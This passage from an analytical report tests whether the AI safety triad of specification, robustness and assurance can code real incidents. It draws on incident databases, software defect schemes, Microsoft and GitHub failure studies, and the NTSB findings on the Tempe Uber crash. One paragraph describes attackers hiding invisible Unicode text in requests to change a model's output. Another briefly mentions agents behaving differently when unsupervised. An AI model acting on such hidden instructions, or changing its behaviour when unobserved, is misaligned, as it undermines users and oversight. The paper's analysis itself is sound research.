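The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker that has now classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains. None of these domains corresponds to the triad of specification, robustness and assurance, and the nearest is "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

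The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives exact counts for an earlier set of 988 incidents. The model put 283 of them under malicious actors, 261 under system failures, 219 under discrimination and toxicity, and 109 under misinformation. All but eight of the system failures are in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". System failures make up 26 percent of the set, close to the figure for generative AI.

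The 26 percent figure underestimates the triad's coverage, because the model can assign each incident to only one domain and the domains mix causes with kinds of harm. The YouTube incident is under toxicity, although it began with a failed filter. Arnold and Toner's skin cancer app, a robustness failure in their brief, would probably go under discrimination, which includes unequal performance across groups. A more generous limit is 57 percent, the share of incidents (560 of 988) that the model classified as unintentional. This limit excludes intentional incidents and assumes that the triad can describe all the others.

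| Collection | Faults in the system only | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, 200 incidents | 45% | below 76% |
| Li and colleagues, 499 generative AI incidents | 24% | below 35% |
| MIT codes, 988 incidents | 26% | 57% |

Hoffmann's 45 percent is probably the best single estimate for the AIID as a whole, because a person coded a random sample and could assign several mechanisms to each incident. But the share has probably fallen since. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, in an edition with about 1,200 incidents, attributed 35 percent of the full set to malicious actors and 22 percent to system failures. Among incidents from 2025, malicious actors accounted for 57 percent. Since the tracker assigns each incident to one domain, a coder could give triad codes to at most the remaining 43 percent of that year's incidents, unless some of the malicious incidents also involved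 a technical failure.

The current edition from the MIT AI Risk Initiative also ranks malicious actors ahead of system failures, and it classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. The Initiative's incident timeline shows that the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents.

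These classifications need some caution. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a comparison with two human reviewers on only ten incidents. The team plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole set with a newer model. Still, two people who coded a partly different collection by hand also found malicious use to be the most common cause, so the overall pattern is unlikely to come from the classifier alone.

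### What reaches the database

All of these percentages describe records in a database that relies on news reports. Hoffmann warns that it contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and probably too few integration harms. Li and colleagues suspect that journalists overreport deepfake impersonations, which the public understands easily. Companies have little reason to publicize faults they find in design and testing, and employees and students who use AI against the rules try to hide it.

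Some of these distortions raise the share of incidents that the three categories can code, and others lower it. The share would be higher with fewer deepfake stories and more reports of faults found in testing, and lower with more reports of integration harms and of students secretly using AI for homework. Companies' production logs record faults that journalists never hear about, but outsiders seldom see those logs. There is no good basis for correcting the percentages by a fixed amount, or even for saying whether they are too high or too low.

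The share also depends on which incidents the editors choose to add. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some of them from older reporting, including a cluster from Kosovo and a number of autonomous vehicle incidents. Suppose the triad covered 24 percent of the roughly 1,470 earlier incidents, and all 148 new ones had been car malfunctions it could code. Coverage would have risen to 31 percent without any change in how AI systems fail.

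Records also differ in how many events they cover. Hoffmann notes that one entry may hold a single harm or a series that a journalist gathered into one story. The surgical robot record rests on a study of 8,061 malfunctions between 2000 and 2013, 144 of which involved a death, but it counts the same in a coverage figure as the record of one defamatory audio clip. The entries are also allegations. Atherton and McGregor (2026) state in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database does not independently adjudicate every factual claim, so a cause code may be assigned to an event that happened differently or did not happen.

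### Coded and usefully coded

An incident can be coded if its report matches one of the definitions, but the code is useful only if it also helps an investigator narrow the search for a repair. The surgical robots meet only the first condition. CSET's first annotators coded them under both robustness and assurance, so the record counts towards the 78 percent. A later CSET annotator, whose note appears in the AI Incident Database, found no evidence that the robots used AI, since surgeons guide them. The two codes may be accurate about the machines, but they lead a reader to research on AI systems when the fault may lie in ordinary mechanics or electronics.

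An AI failure described by Hoffmann shows the problem in a system that did make decisions. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated care for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. The specification code fits because the state did not intend those results. But it would also fit if the software had correctly applied a bad formula chosen by the state, and the repair would then be a new formula instead of a corrected program. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. For such cases, Hoffmann suggests a complaints procedure with human review. This would help with either fault, but the specification code gives no reason to consider it.

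In other incidents the triad describes only part of the cause. In several of Li and colleagues' incidents, someone presented false information from a language model in court. They assigned two failure modes, hallucination and improper use, and considered both necessary for the harm. A coder using the triad would probably enter specification for the invented material. That code is reasonable and may interest the model's developer, but it omits the fact that nobody checked the citations, which a law firm needs to know to prevent a recurrence.

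## Software engineering codes for configuration, integration and deployment faults

Software engineers were classifying the causes of failures long before anyone kept a list of AI incidents. Their codes cover faults that the triad leaves out, such as a wrong setting, a mismatch between two programs or a badly planned release. They are also based on better evidence, because the person assigning a code usually works for the organization that ran the system and can often see how a colleague repaired it.

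### Orthogonal Defect Classification

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme from IBM that researchers still use. The scheme aims to give a development team feedback while it is still building a product. Whenever programmers correct a defect, they record it as one of eight types, depending on what the correction changed.

| Defect type | What the correction changes |
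|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability or interface, which requires a formal design change |
| Algorithm | The method for carrying out a task, without a design change |
| Interface | How a component interacts with other components or device drivers |
| Checking | How the program validates data before using it |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as the starting value of a variable |
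| Timing/serialization | How the program manages shared and real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in software libraries, change management or version control |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |

The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. Chillarege and colleagues measured the extra work, which took from less than a minute to four minutes per defect.

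Chillarege and colleagues have the programmer record the type of defect, and the team works out from the pattern of types at which stage the defects entered the product. Function defects point to the high-level design, even if a tester finds them much later, and timing defects point to the detailed design. A programmer who has just rewritten an interface knows that it was an interface defect. Chillarege and colleagues rejected asking programmers for the stage directly because the answers are guesses, and called schemes that do so "good opinion surveys".

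In a healthy project, function defects become rarer as testing proceeds. Chillarege and colleagues tried the method on an IBM component with a difficult history. In its last period, which roughly matched the system test, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects rose to nearly half of the total. More testing would have found more function defects, but the pattern suggested that the team should review the design. The researchers already knew that the project had gone badly, so the trial shows that the codes can describe a known problem, but it is weaker evidence that a team would have acted on the codes in time.

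The scheme separately records a defect's trigger, which is the condition that allowed the defect to surface. A trigger can be a change, such as a move to new hardware, or a circumstance, such as a heavy workload. Analysts can learn something about how the team built the product from a defect's type, and about what the team failed to test from its trigger.

IBM's records of memory corruption in its MVS operating system show why the second field is useful. Timing triggered only 12.4 percent of these defects, although staff commonly believed it triggered most of them, which would have justified testing on many hardware configurations. The main trigger was boundary conditions (values at the edge of what a program allows). Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find many more defects for the same money or less. In another case, reviewers of a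 design found no interface defects by checking its compatibility with other products, although the product interacted with many. The review team turned out to have nobody with experience across products, and IBM held a second review.

According to *What is Orthogonal Defect Classification?*, a page on Chillarege's website, the method works on any change, and customer issues and trouble tickets are good material for it, so it can describe at least part of an AI incident. In Arnold and Toner's invented blackout, the power company would record a checking defect, a more specific code than "robustness", because its repair was to validate the incoming data. The grid operator, whose engineer put simulated data into the live feed, would record a defect only if it then changed something, for example by separating the test feed from the live one.

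Alannsary (2026), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, adapts the scheme to AI by adding three attributes (data, learning and thinking) and a "catastrophic" level of severity. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses the 1992 types unchanged to compare defects in code written by people and by AI models. It assigns the types by mapping the rules of automatic code-checking tools to the IBM list. This takes little effort but loses the original advantage, because the tools assign a type before a programmer has repaired the defect.

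### Google's triggers and root causes

Google's engineers also separate the trigger from the root cause. *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, gives figures for both from a sample of thousands of postmortems written between 2010 and 2017. Google's own changes triggered most of the outages. Releases of new programs, which Google calls binary pushes, triggered 37 percent, and releases of new configurations triggered 31 percent. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9 percent and processing pipelines 6 percent. Service provider changes, performance decay and capacity management triggered 5 percent each, and hardware 2 percent.

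The list of root causes looks quite different, with software first at 41.35 percent, followed by development process failure (20.23), complex system behaviours (16.90), deployment planning (6.74) and network failure (2.75). Google does not list the categories that make up the remaining 12 percent.

A company that recorded only triggers would learn from these figures that releases are dangerous, but its engineers already know that, and it can't stop releasing software. It could learn from the root causes what to improve about its releases. Two root causes, development process failure and deployment planning, describe how people organized the work. Together they make up 27 percent, and the triad has no category for either.

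Google does not cross-tabulate the two lists, so readers cannot tell how many of the bad configuration releases came from poor planning and how many from faulty software. The category "complex system behaviours" is also about as vague as anything in the triad. The figures predate today's AI services, so they are useful mainly as a model for record-keeping.

### Severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services

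The fullest published breakdown for generative AI comes from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's GPT models through its cloud. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers the company's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Its general statistics are based on hundreds of thousands of incidents. Its analysis of symptoms, causes and fixes uses a much smaller set of severe incidents that had a detailed root cause analysis. The size of that set is confidential under company policy. The coders assigned each incident one symptom, one root cause and one fix, choosing the most prominent where several applied.

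The most common symptom was degraded performance (49.8 percent), followed by failed deployment of a model or its resources (35.7 percent). In the other 14.5 percent, the service returned a bad result without an error message, a symptom Chen and colleagues call invalid inference.

| Root cause | Share | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Maintenance problems such as worn-out processors (17.8), network (4.7), storage (4.7) |
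| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings (13.1), updates that clash with other settings (6.4), missing or too rigid settings (5.0) |
| Code bug | 21.5% | Failure to validate data (6.7), mishandled exceptions (6.3), bugs across several systems (6.3), content filters (2.2) |
| External usage | 14.1% | Incorrect use by customers |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Staff mistakes, such as outdated dependencies or expired credentials |

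In one configuration error, engineers set up far fewer copies of a model during maintenance than the service needed, and performance collapsed. In a case of unvalidated data, the service accepted a customer's malformed dataset and passed it to the systems that adapt models to customers' data, where the job failed. Neither incident involved a fault in the model.

Chen and colleagues report that unexpected output can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse, and that a damaged processor can make a model produce gibberish. An outsider who sees only the gibberish cannot tell which of these caused it, no matter how fine the categories are.

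The first fix is also an unreliable guide to the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent by changing code. Improvised fixes ended 22.4 percent, rollbacks to an earlier version 15.2 percent, configuration fixes 13.0 percent, infrastructure fixes 12.1 percent, and action by customers or partners 10.0 percent. In the other 19.7 percent, the service recovered without intervention. Engineers on call want to restore the service quickly and may leave the underlying fault for later. An organization that used the IBM scheme would therefore have to code the lasting correction, if anyone made one.

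These causes are not much easier to tell apart than those of the triad. An expired credential counts as an operation error, but it could also be classed as a wrong setting, which Chen and colleagues likewise attribute mostly to human mistakes. The malformed dataset began as a customer's error and then became a bug.

A later study covers a different set of incidents at the same company. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, took all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. They sorted them into four categories:

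| Category | Incidents | Commonest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts (about 40% of the category), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates (26%), bad machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing headers (81%), invalid output (19%) |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faults during releases (33%) |

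The inference engine is the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Chen and colleagues have no category for inference engine failures, and much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about where AI services fail comes from this difference in codes. A timeout or a crash describes what the engine did, but not why. Chen and colleagues would probably have recorded many of these events under degraded performance and then looked for a cause in the hardware, the settings or the customer's request.

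In one case Ranganathan and colleagues describe, customers' long requests ended in timeout errors because the front end stopped waiting before the back end completed them. Each part did what its own rules required, which makes this an integration fault, but the scheme has no code for that. The repair was to send the answer in pieces as the model produced it, so that the connection stayed active. The label "inference engine" identifies the team that should investigate, but not the mismatch in how long the two parts allowed for a request.

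When an incident had several contributing causes, the coders used the one that appeared first in the incident summary. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it makes the code depend on how the engineer wrote the summary. It may also favour whatever the engineer noticed first, which will often be a symptom.

Configuration errors also account for more than the 16 percent of incidents classed as model configuration, because about eight incidents involving wrong deployment templates are classed under infrastructure. With those included, configuration errors come to about 33 of the 156 incidents, or 21 percent, which is not far from the 24.5 percent in the earlier study.

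In 75 incidents, nearly half of the total, staff only monitored the service. Some of these problems were transient or cleared up without help. A scheme that classifies corrections could not code incidents where nothing was corrected, so it could not simply replace the codes that Microsoft's engineers use.

### Failures on users' own machines

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failures that people encounter when they run open AI models on their own computers instead of through a cloud service. They started with 5,302 reports that users of three model families, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, had posted on the software site GitHub before late April 2025. They searched these for words such as "error" and "crash", then read the results to remove feature requests, duplicates and reports without a confirmed failure, which left 705. Two people independently coded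 each failure for its symptom, root cause and the stage at which it occurred.

| Root cause | Reports | Share | Of these, incorrect output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 320 | 45.4% | 69 |
| User configuration and usage | 181 | 25.7% | 70 |
| Software defect | 101 | 14.3% | 63 |
| Data and input | 83 | 11.8% | 37 |
| Unknown | 20 | 2.8% | 0 |

Yu and colleagues give the first share as 45.7 percent, and other researchers have repeated that figure, but 320 of 705 is 45.4 percent. The largest single cause, with 151 reports, was an incompatible version of a software library. The effects varied in Yu and colleagues' examples. One wrong version made a program crash, another made a program freeze while it was adapting a model to new data, and a third made a model answer six or seven times more slowly.

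The last column is the most relevant for comparison with the triad. It covers 239 cases in which the model ran but its output was wrong, most often meaningless or repetitive. Of these, 139 (58 percent) came from the environment or from the way the user had configured or called the software. Another 41 came from defects in the tokenizer and related text processing, which turn text into the units that a model reads and back again. An outside observer would probably describe all 239 as failures of the model, but better alignment would have fixed very few of them.

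Users who run their own models have to assemble many pieces of software that a cloud provider would manage for them, so a high share of environment faults is unsurprising. The sample also depends on what people report on GitHub. They ask the developers for help when a model will not start, but they may not notice a plausible false answer, or may not regard it as a bug. Qwen users wrote 449 of the 705 reports, so the totals mostly reflect their problems.

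Changes over time are informative here, as they were in the IBM scheme. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share of user configuration faults fell from 27.1 to 11.8 percent, while software defects rose from 4.7 to 26.5 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 is much easier to configure and that the remaining users ran into harder problems. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. The published percentages match 107 reports for Llama 2 and 34 for Llama 3, which would mean that configuration faults fell from 29 to 4 and software defects rose from 5 to 9. Coding a few reports differently would change the second trend considerably.

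The studies do not use the same vocabulary either. Yu and colleagues count a library with the wrong version as an environment fault. Chen and colleagues would call it an operation error if a staff member had introduced an outdated library, and a configuration issue if two settings had clashed after an update. Under the 1992 scheme it might be a build/package/merge defect. The percentages of faults labelled "environment" or "configuration" therefore can't be compared directly across studies.

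### Faults between components

An AI product often consists of several programs, such as one that searches a company's documents, a language model that writes an answer from them, and tools that carry out actions. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classify 150 incidents in such systems by the boundary where the failure began. They took 97 from the public records of twelve open-source projects and 53 from companies. The categories are retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration (28), which coordinates the other parts, and integration (24).

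One of the company incidents illustrates a boundary fault. A system found relevant documents by converting the documents and the user's question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looking for close matches. A scheduled job reprocessed the documents with a new embedding model, but the questions still went through the old one. The search program kept returning documents, most of them now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Each program was working normally and every automatic check passed. The useful code identifies the mismatch, because the repair is to make sure that documents and questions always go through the same model.

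Paul and Nandy's figures deserve caution, however. In the integration failure they call the "most insidious", a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs, failed an equality test and caused the system to drop 23 percent of its results. This could not happen in standard double-precision arithmetic, where neighbouring stored numbers near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two thresholds differ by only 10⁻¹⁷ and round to the same stored number, so the test would have passed. Something else may have caused the failure, but then the published root cause is wrong.

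Their totals raise a further doubt. Paul and Nandy report silent degradation, in which wrong outputs pass all health checks, in 51 percent of incidents. They report semantic errors, in which an output has the right format but the wrong meaning and health checks do not detect it, in 22 percent. Semantic errors sound like a special case of silent degradation, so nearly all of the 22 percent should also be among the 51. But only 11 percent of incidents show two or more of the patterns they looked for, so at most half of the semantic errors can also count as silent degradation.

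The choice of incidents also favours boundary faults. Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, and left out cloud outages unless the system's design had made them worse. The study is useful for its list of 23 kinds of failure, but much less useful for estimating how common each kind is.

Other researchers have found similar faults without relying on these incidents. *LIDL* (2026) describes "integration defects" between ordinary code and a language model, which arise from the wording of a prompt, the handling of context or a setting. In one case, a missing prompt template was the root cause of behaviour that suggested a fault in the logic for choosing between agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) attributes 72 faults to dependency and environment management, 47 to failure handling and 15 to compatibility with the underlying platform.

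A few of these schemes treat the prompt as a component that can be faulty. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examines 409 bugs in software for building AI agents and has a code for faults in predefined prompts. In one such bug, a manager agent could not delegate work because its prompt called a parameter "request" when the program expected "task". This is an ordinary interface defect, except that one side of the interface was written in English. Only eight of the bugs have this code. But the study covers bugs in the frameworks themselves, and operators write most of their own prompts, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how often prompt edits cause problems in running products.

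### How much of this the triad could code

None of these researchers used the triad, so any estimate of how many of their records it covers must rely on the categories they did use. Specification, as the AI Incident Database broadly defines it, would again cover nearly all of them. Robustness would cover far fewer if the word "unsafely" in its definition is applied literally, because a service that returns an error message has usually not endangered anyone.

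A more informative estimate includes only incidents in which the system kept running but gave wrong or unwanted output. A generous coder could also include, as robustness failures, incidents in which unusual inputs, heavy demand or a fault elsewhere in the system stopped it from working properly.

| Study | Wrong output only | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 14.5% | up to 35% |
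| Ranganathan and colleagues | 3% | 45% |
| Yu and colleagues | 34% | 40% |
| Paul and Nandy | 51–73% | up to 96% |

In Chen and colleagues' study, the first figure is the share of incidents whose symptom was invalid inference. This includes poor responses (10.7 percent) and content filters that let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests (3.8 percent). The generous figure adds unvalidated data and incorrect use by customers, which together make up 20.8 percent of root causes. Some of those incidents probably also had invalid inference as their symptom and so are counted twice, which would make the true total lower than 35 percent.

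Only about five of Ranganathan and colleagues' incidents involved invalid output, and a wrong setting caused all of them. A very generous reading adds about 65 timeouts and cases of exhausted resources, by assuming that long requests or heavy demand caused every one.

Yu and colleagues recorded 239 cases of incorrect output, 34 percent of all reports. Adding 46 crashes caused by damaged files or numerical problems brings the share to 40 percent. But few of the 239 cases resemble the problems that alignment researchers study. Yu and colleagues recorded only 15 cases of a model not following instructions, about 2 percent of all reports.

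The lower figure for Paul and Nandy counts only silent degradation, and the 73 percent figure adds all the semantic errors, assuming none overlap. The generous reading also includes failures that spread from one component to the next. Given the doubts about this study, its row is weak evidence.

Assurance could raise all of these estimates. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of generative AI incidents in Chen and colleagues' larger set, compared with 13.7 percent for Microsoft's other cloud services. On Ranganathan and colleagues' platform, automatic detection missed 41 of 156 incidents. Under the looser reading of assurance, a coder would apply that code to many of these incidents. Chen and colleagues explain that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. This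 suggests better monitoring was possible, so a strict reading of "could not" would exclude most of these cases.

The range from 3 percent to more than half reflects which events each team collected more than how AI fails. A cloud provider's alarm goes off when requests fail, but not when a model gives a confident wrong answer. People running a model at home see its output and complain when it is garbled. Paul and Nandy looked specifically for systems in which one component can mislead another. For severe incidents at a large AI provider, the 14.5 percent from Chen and colleagues is the best single figure available, because it comes from several years of records and the researchers coded symptoms separately from causes.

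Some incidents in these records fit the triad well. Certain Unicode characters are invisible on screen, but a language model still reads them, so an attacker could hide text in a user's request and change the response. Microsoft's engineers dealt with this by removing the characters before the request reached the model. "Robustness" describes the weakness correctly and indicates the kind of repair needed, although the IBM scheme's "checking" indicates it more directly.

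These percentages cannot be compared directly with the triad's coverage of news-based databases, because most of the events would not qualify as harm or near-harm in such a database. If a customer's adapted model is unavailable in one region for an afternoon, or a hobbyist's copy of Llama crashes on Windows, that is a reliability problem that journalists will not report and the AI Incident Database would have no reason to list. Severity in Microsoft's records measures the effect on customers and the service, not injury, discrimination or fraud. None of the four studies includes a count of the incidents that hurt someone, so the harmless ones can't be excluded to recalculate the triad's coverage.

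Software defect codes, in turn, don't apply to the deepfake scams and fake nude images that are common in the public databases but hardly appear in these logs. An engineer could reasonably object that the triad's low coverage of outages is no more a flaw than the failure of "build/package/merge" to describe a fraud.

The two kinds of record overlap where a fault in a running service produces output that could hurt someone, and their codes then give competing causes for the same incident. Content filters are the clearest example in Microsoft's data. Filter malfunctions were the symptom in 3.8 percent of the severe incidents, but bugs in the filter code were the root cause in only 2.2 percent. Even if every such bug led to a malfunction, about two in five malfunctions had some other cause. A journalist reporting one of these would probably write that the company's AI had produced harmful content.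 An annotator working from that story could reasonably enter "specification", while the engineer might have traced the same malfunction to a wrong setting.

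## Safety science codes for human and organizational causes

An engineer can correct the wrong setting behind a faulty content filter, but the code "configuration" does not record who should have checked the setting or why nobody did. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents have long had to answer such questions, and safety scientists have given them two kinds of method. One is a list of codes that covers people and organizations as well as machines, and the other is a procedure for tracing causes that ends in an explanation instead of a code.

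### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann described in 2000, is the aviation industry's system for classifying human error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists HFACS's four levels as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences.

Suppose a tired pilot lands too fast in fog and runs off the runway. A coder would record landing too fast as the unsafe act, and the fog and tiredness as preconditions. If a supervisor had put the pilot on a fourth night shift in a row, the coder would add unsafe supervision. If the airline had cut its staff so far that the supervisor had nobody else to send, the coder would add an organizational influence. One accident can have a code at every level, and a different person would have to fix the problem at each level.

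The list is based on the assumption that a person was at the controls. When software is flying the plane, an incident coder can classify the software only under preconditions, as part of the human operator's surroundings.

### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents happen when the controls that should keep a system within safe limits are missing or inadequate. A controller can be a driver, a program, a manager or a regulator. Each gives commands, receives feedback and acts on an internal model of what it controls, which can be wrong even when nothing has broken. For example, a working thermostat on a sunny wall will switch off the heating in a cold house because the wall is warmer than the rest of the house.

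CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's procedure for applying this model to an accident. The analyst first defines the loss and the hazard that led to it, then diagrams the controllers and the commands and feedback between them. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses that affected several controllers at once, such as poor communication, and recommends changes. CAST has no fixed list of causes, so it is hard to tally findings across analyses.

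### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

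| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
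| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the impact, but it therefore never detected that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

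The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than the engineers allowed it to use. They had also programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the software still would not brake hard if doing so could only make the collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

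The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber had set these to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the car avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

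The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her last downward look began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators she had been using the tablet operators used to note unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such use. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

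Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. After the new tablet made the second job simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the videos, and when they did it was usually after a complaint. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos. Uber's self-driving unit had more than a thousand employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

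The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency at Uber as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

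The NTSB's six recommendations concern oversight and safety management, not how software should recognize pedestrians. In two of them, the NTSB asked the federal road safety agency to make test companies submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary, and to evaluate them. In two more, it asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It also asked the association of state vehicle authorities to pass the lesson on to other states, and Uber to finish building a safety management system. Uber had already changed the software by then, so the lack of a software recommendation does not mean that the NTSB thought the software harmless.

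### What the triad keeps and loses

A coder could sort the main findings as follows.

| Finding | Triad | HFACS level |
|---|---|---|
| The software kept relabelling Herzberg and mispredicted her path | Robustness or specification | Precondition |
| The software held back from hard braking | Specification, in the strict sense | Precondition |
| The operator watched a television show | Assurance, read loosely | Unsafe act |
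| Operators grow complacent when a machine rarely fails | None | Precondition |
| Supervisors rarely checked the videos | None | Unsafe supervision |
| Uber removed the second operator | None | Unsafe supervision or organizational influence |
| Uber had no safety division or safety plan | None | Organizational influence |
| Arizona did not review test plans | None | None |

The triad does better than HFACS on the first two rows. It separates software that misread the road from software that followed a bad rule correctly, while HFACS puts both under the operator's surroundings. These rows matter because better software alone would probably have saved Herzberg. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognized her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repair, but the result is plausible given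 how specific the original faults were.

The triad omits nearly everything that the NTSB wrote recommendations about. HFACS covers most of it, although the boundary between its upper levels is uncertain. For example, removing the second operator was a decision about both supervising each car and staffing the whole fleet. Neither list covers Arizona's inaction, since the original HFACS has no level above the organization.

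A CAST analyst would treat the software, the operator, her supervisors, Uber's managers and the state as controllers, and ask the same questions about each. The software's model of the road contained a stationary object, or a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The operator probably believed the car could manage without her. The supervisors knew little about what she was doing because they did not watch the videos. In all three cases a controller had an inaccurate or incomplete picture of the situation, and neither list of codes shows that they share this problem.

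An analyst using CAST would also ask why Uber's knowledge of the jaywalking hazard did not reach the software's design, which the NTSB's findings do not explain. Uber trained its operators with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers, operators routinely met real ones, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Learning why the knowledge was not used might lead to a repair that also helps with future hazards, but finding out requires questioning the engineers, which a database editor cannot do.

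### Raji and Dobbe's critique

Tempe is also the first case in Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which criticizes the vocabulary of AI safety research. The paper compares three problems from a list that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016 with real events. It criticizes that list, not the triad, but the two are closely related. The ICLR workshop placed two of the three problems, side effects and safe exploration, under specification and robustness. The third, scalable oversight, concerns systems whose behaviour takes too many resources to evaluate often.

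Raji and Dobbe use the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of the safe exploration problem, in which a system does harm while it is still learning. Uber was in effect testing an unfinished product on the public and expected it to fail, so Raji and Dobbe argue that the missing safeguards deserve more attention than the failure to recognize a pedestrian. The NTSB similarly held that the danger of an immature system depends on the safeguards around it.

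They then consider whether the crash fits "absent supervision", a problem from the gridworlds paper, since the operator was not watching. They reject this because Uber could have checked on its operators but rarely did. The fit is also poor because the gridworld problem concerns an agent that behaves differently when its supervisor is away, and Uber's software would have driven the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

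They write that the NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause, but the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed the contributing factors at Uber to its safety culture. This mistake makes the case seem to support their argument more than it does. They also conclude that the primary cause was people's failure to engage with a safety feature, not the feature's technical function. That understates what the NTSB found about the car. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own, and an engineer would call both of these technical functions.

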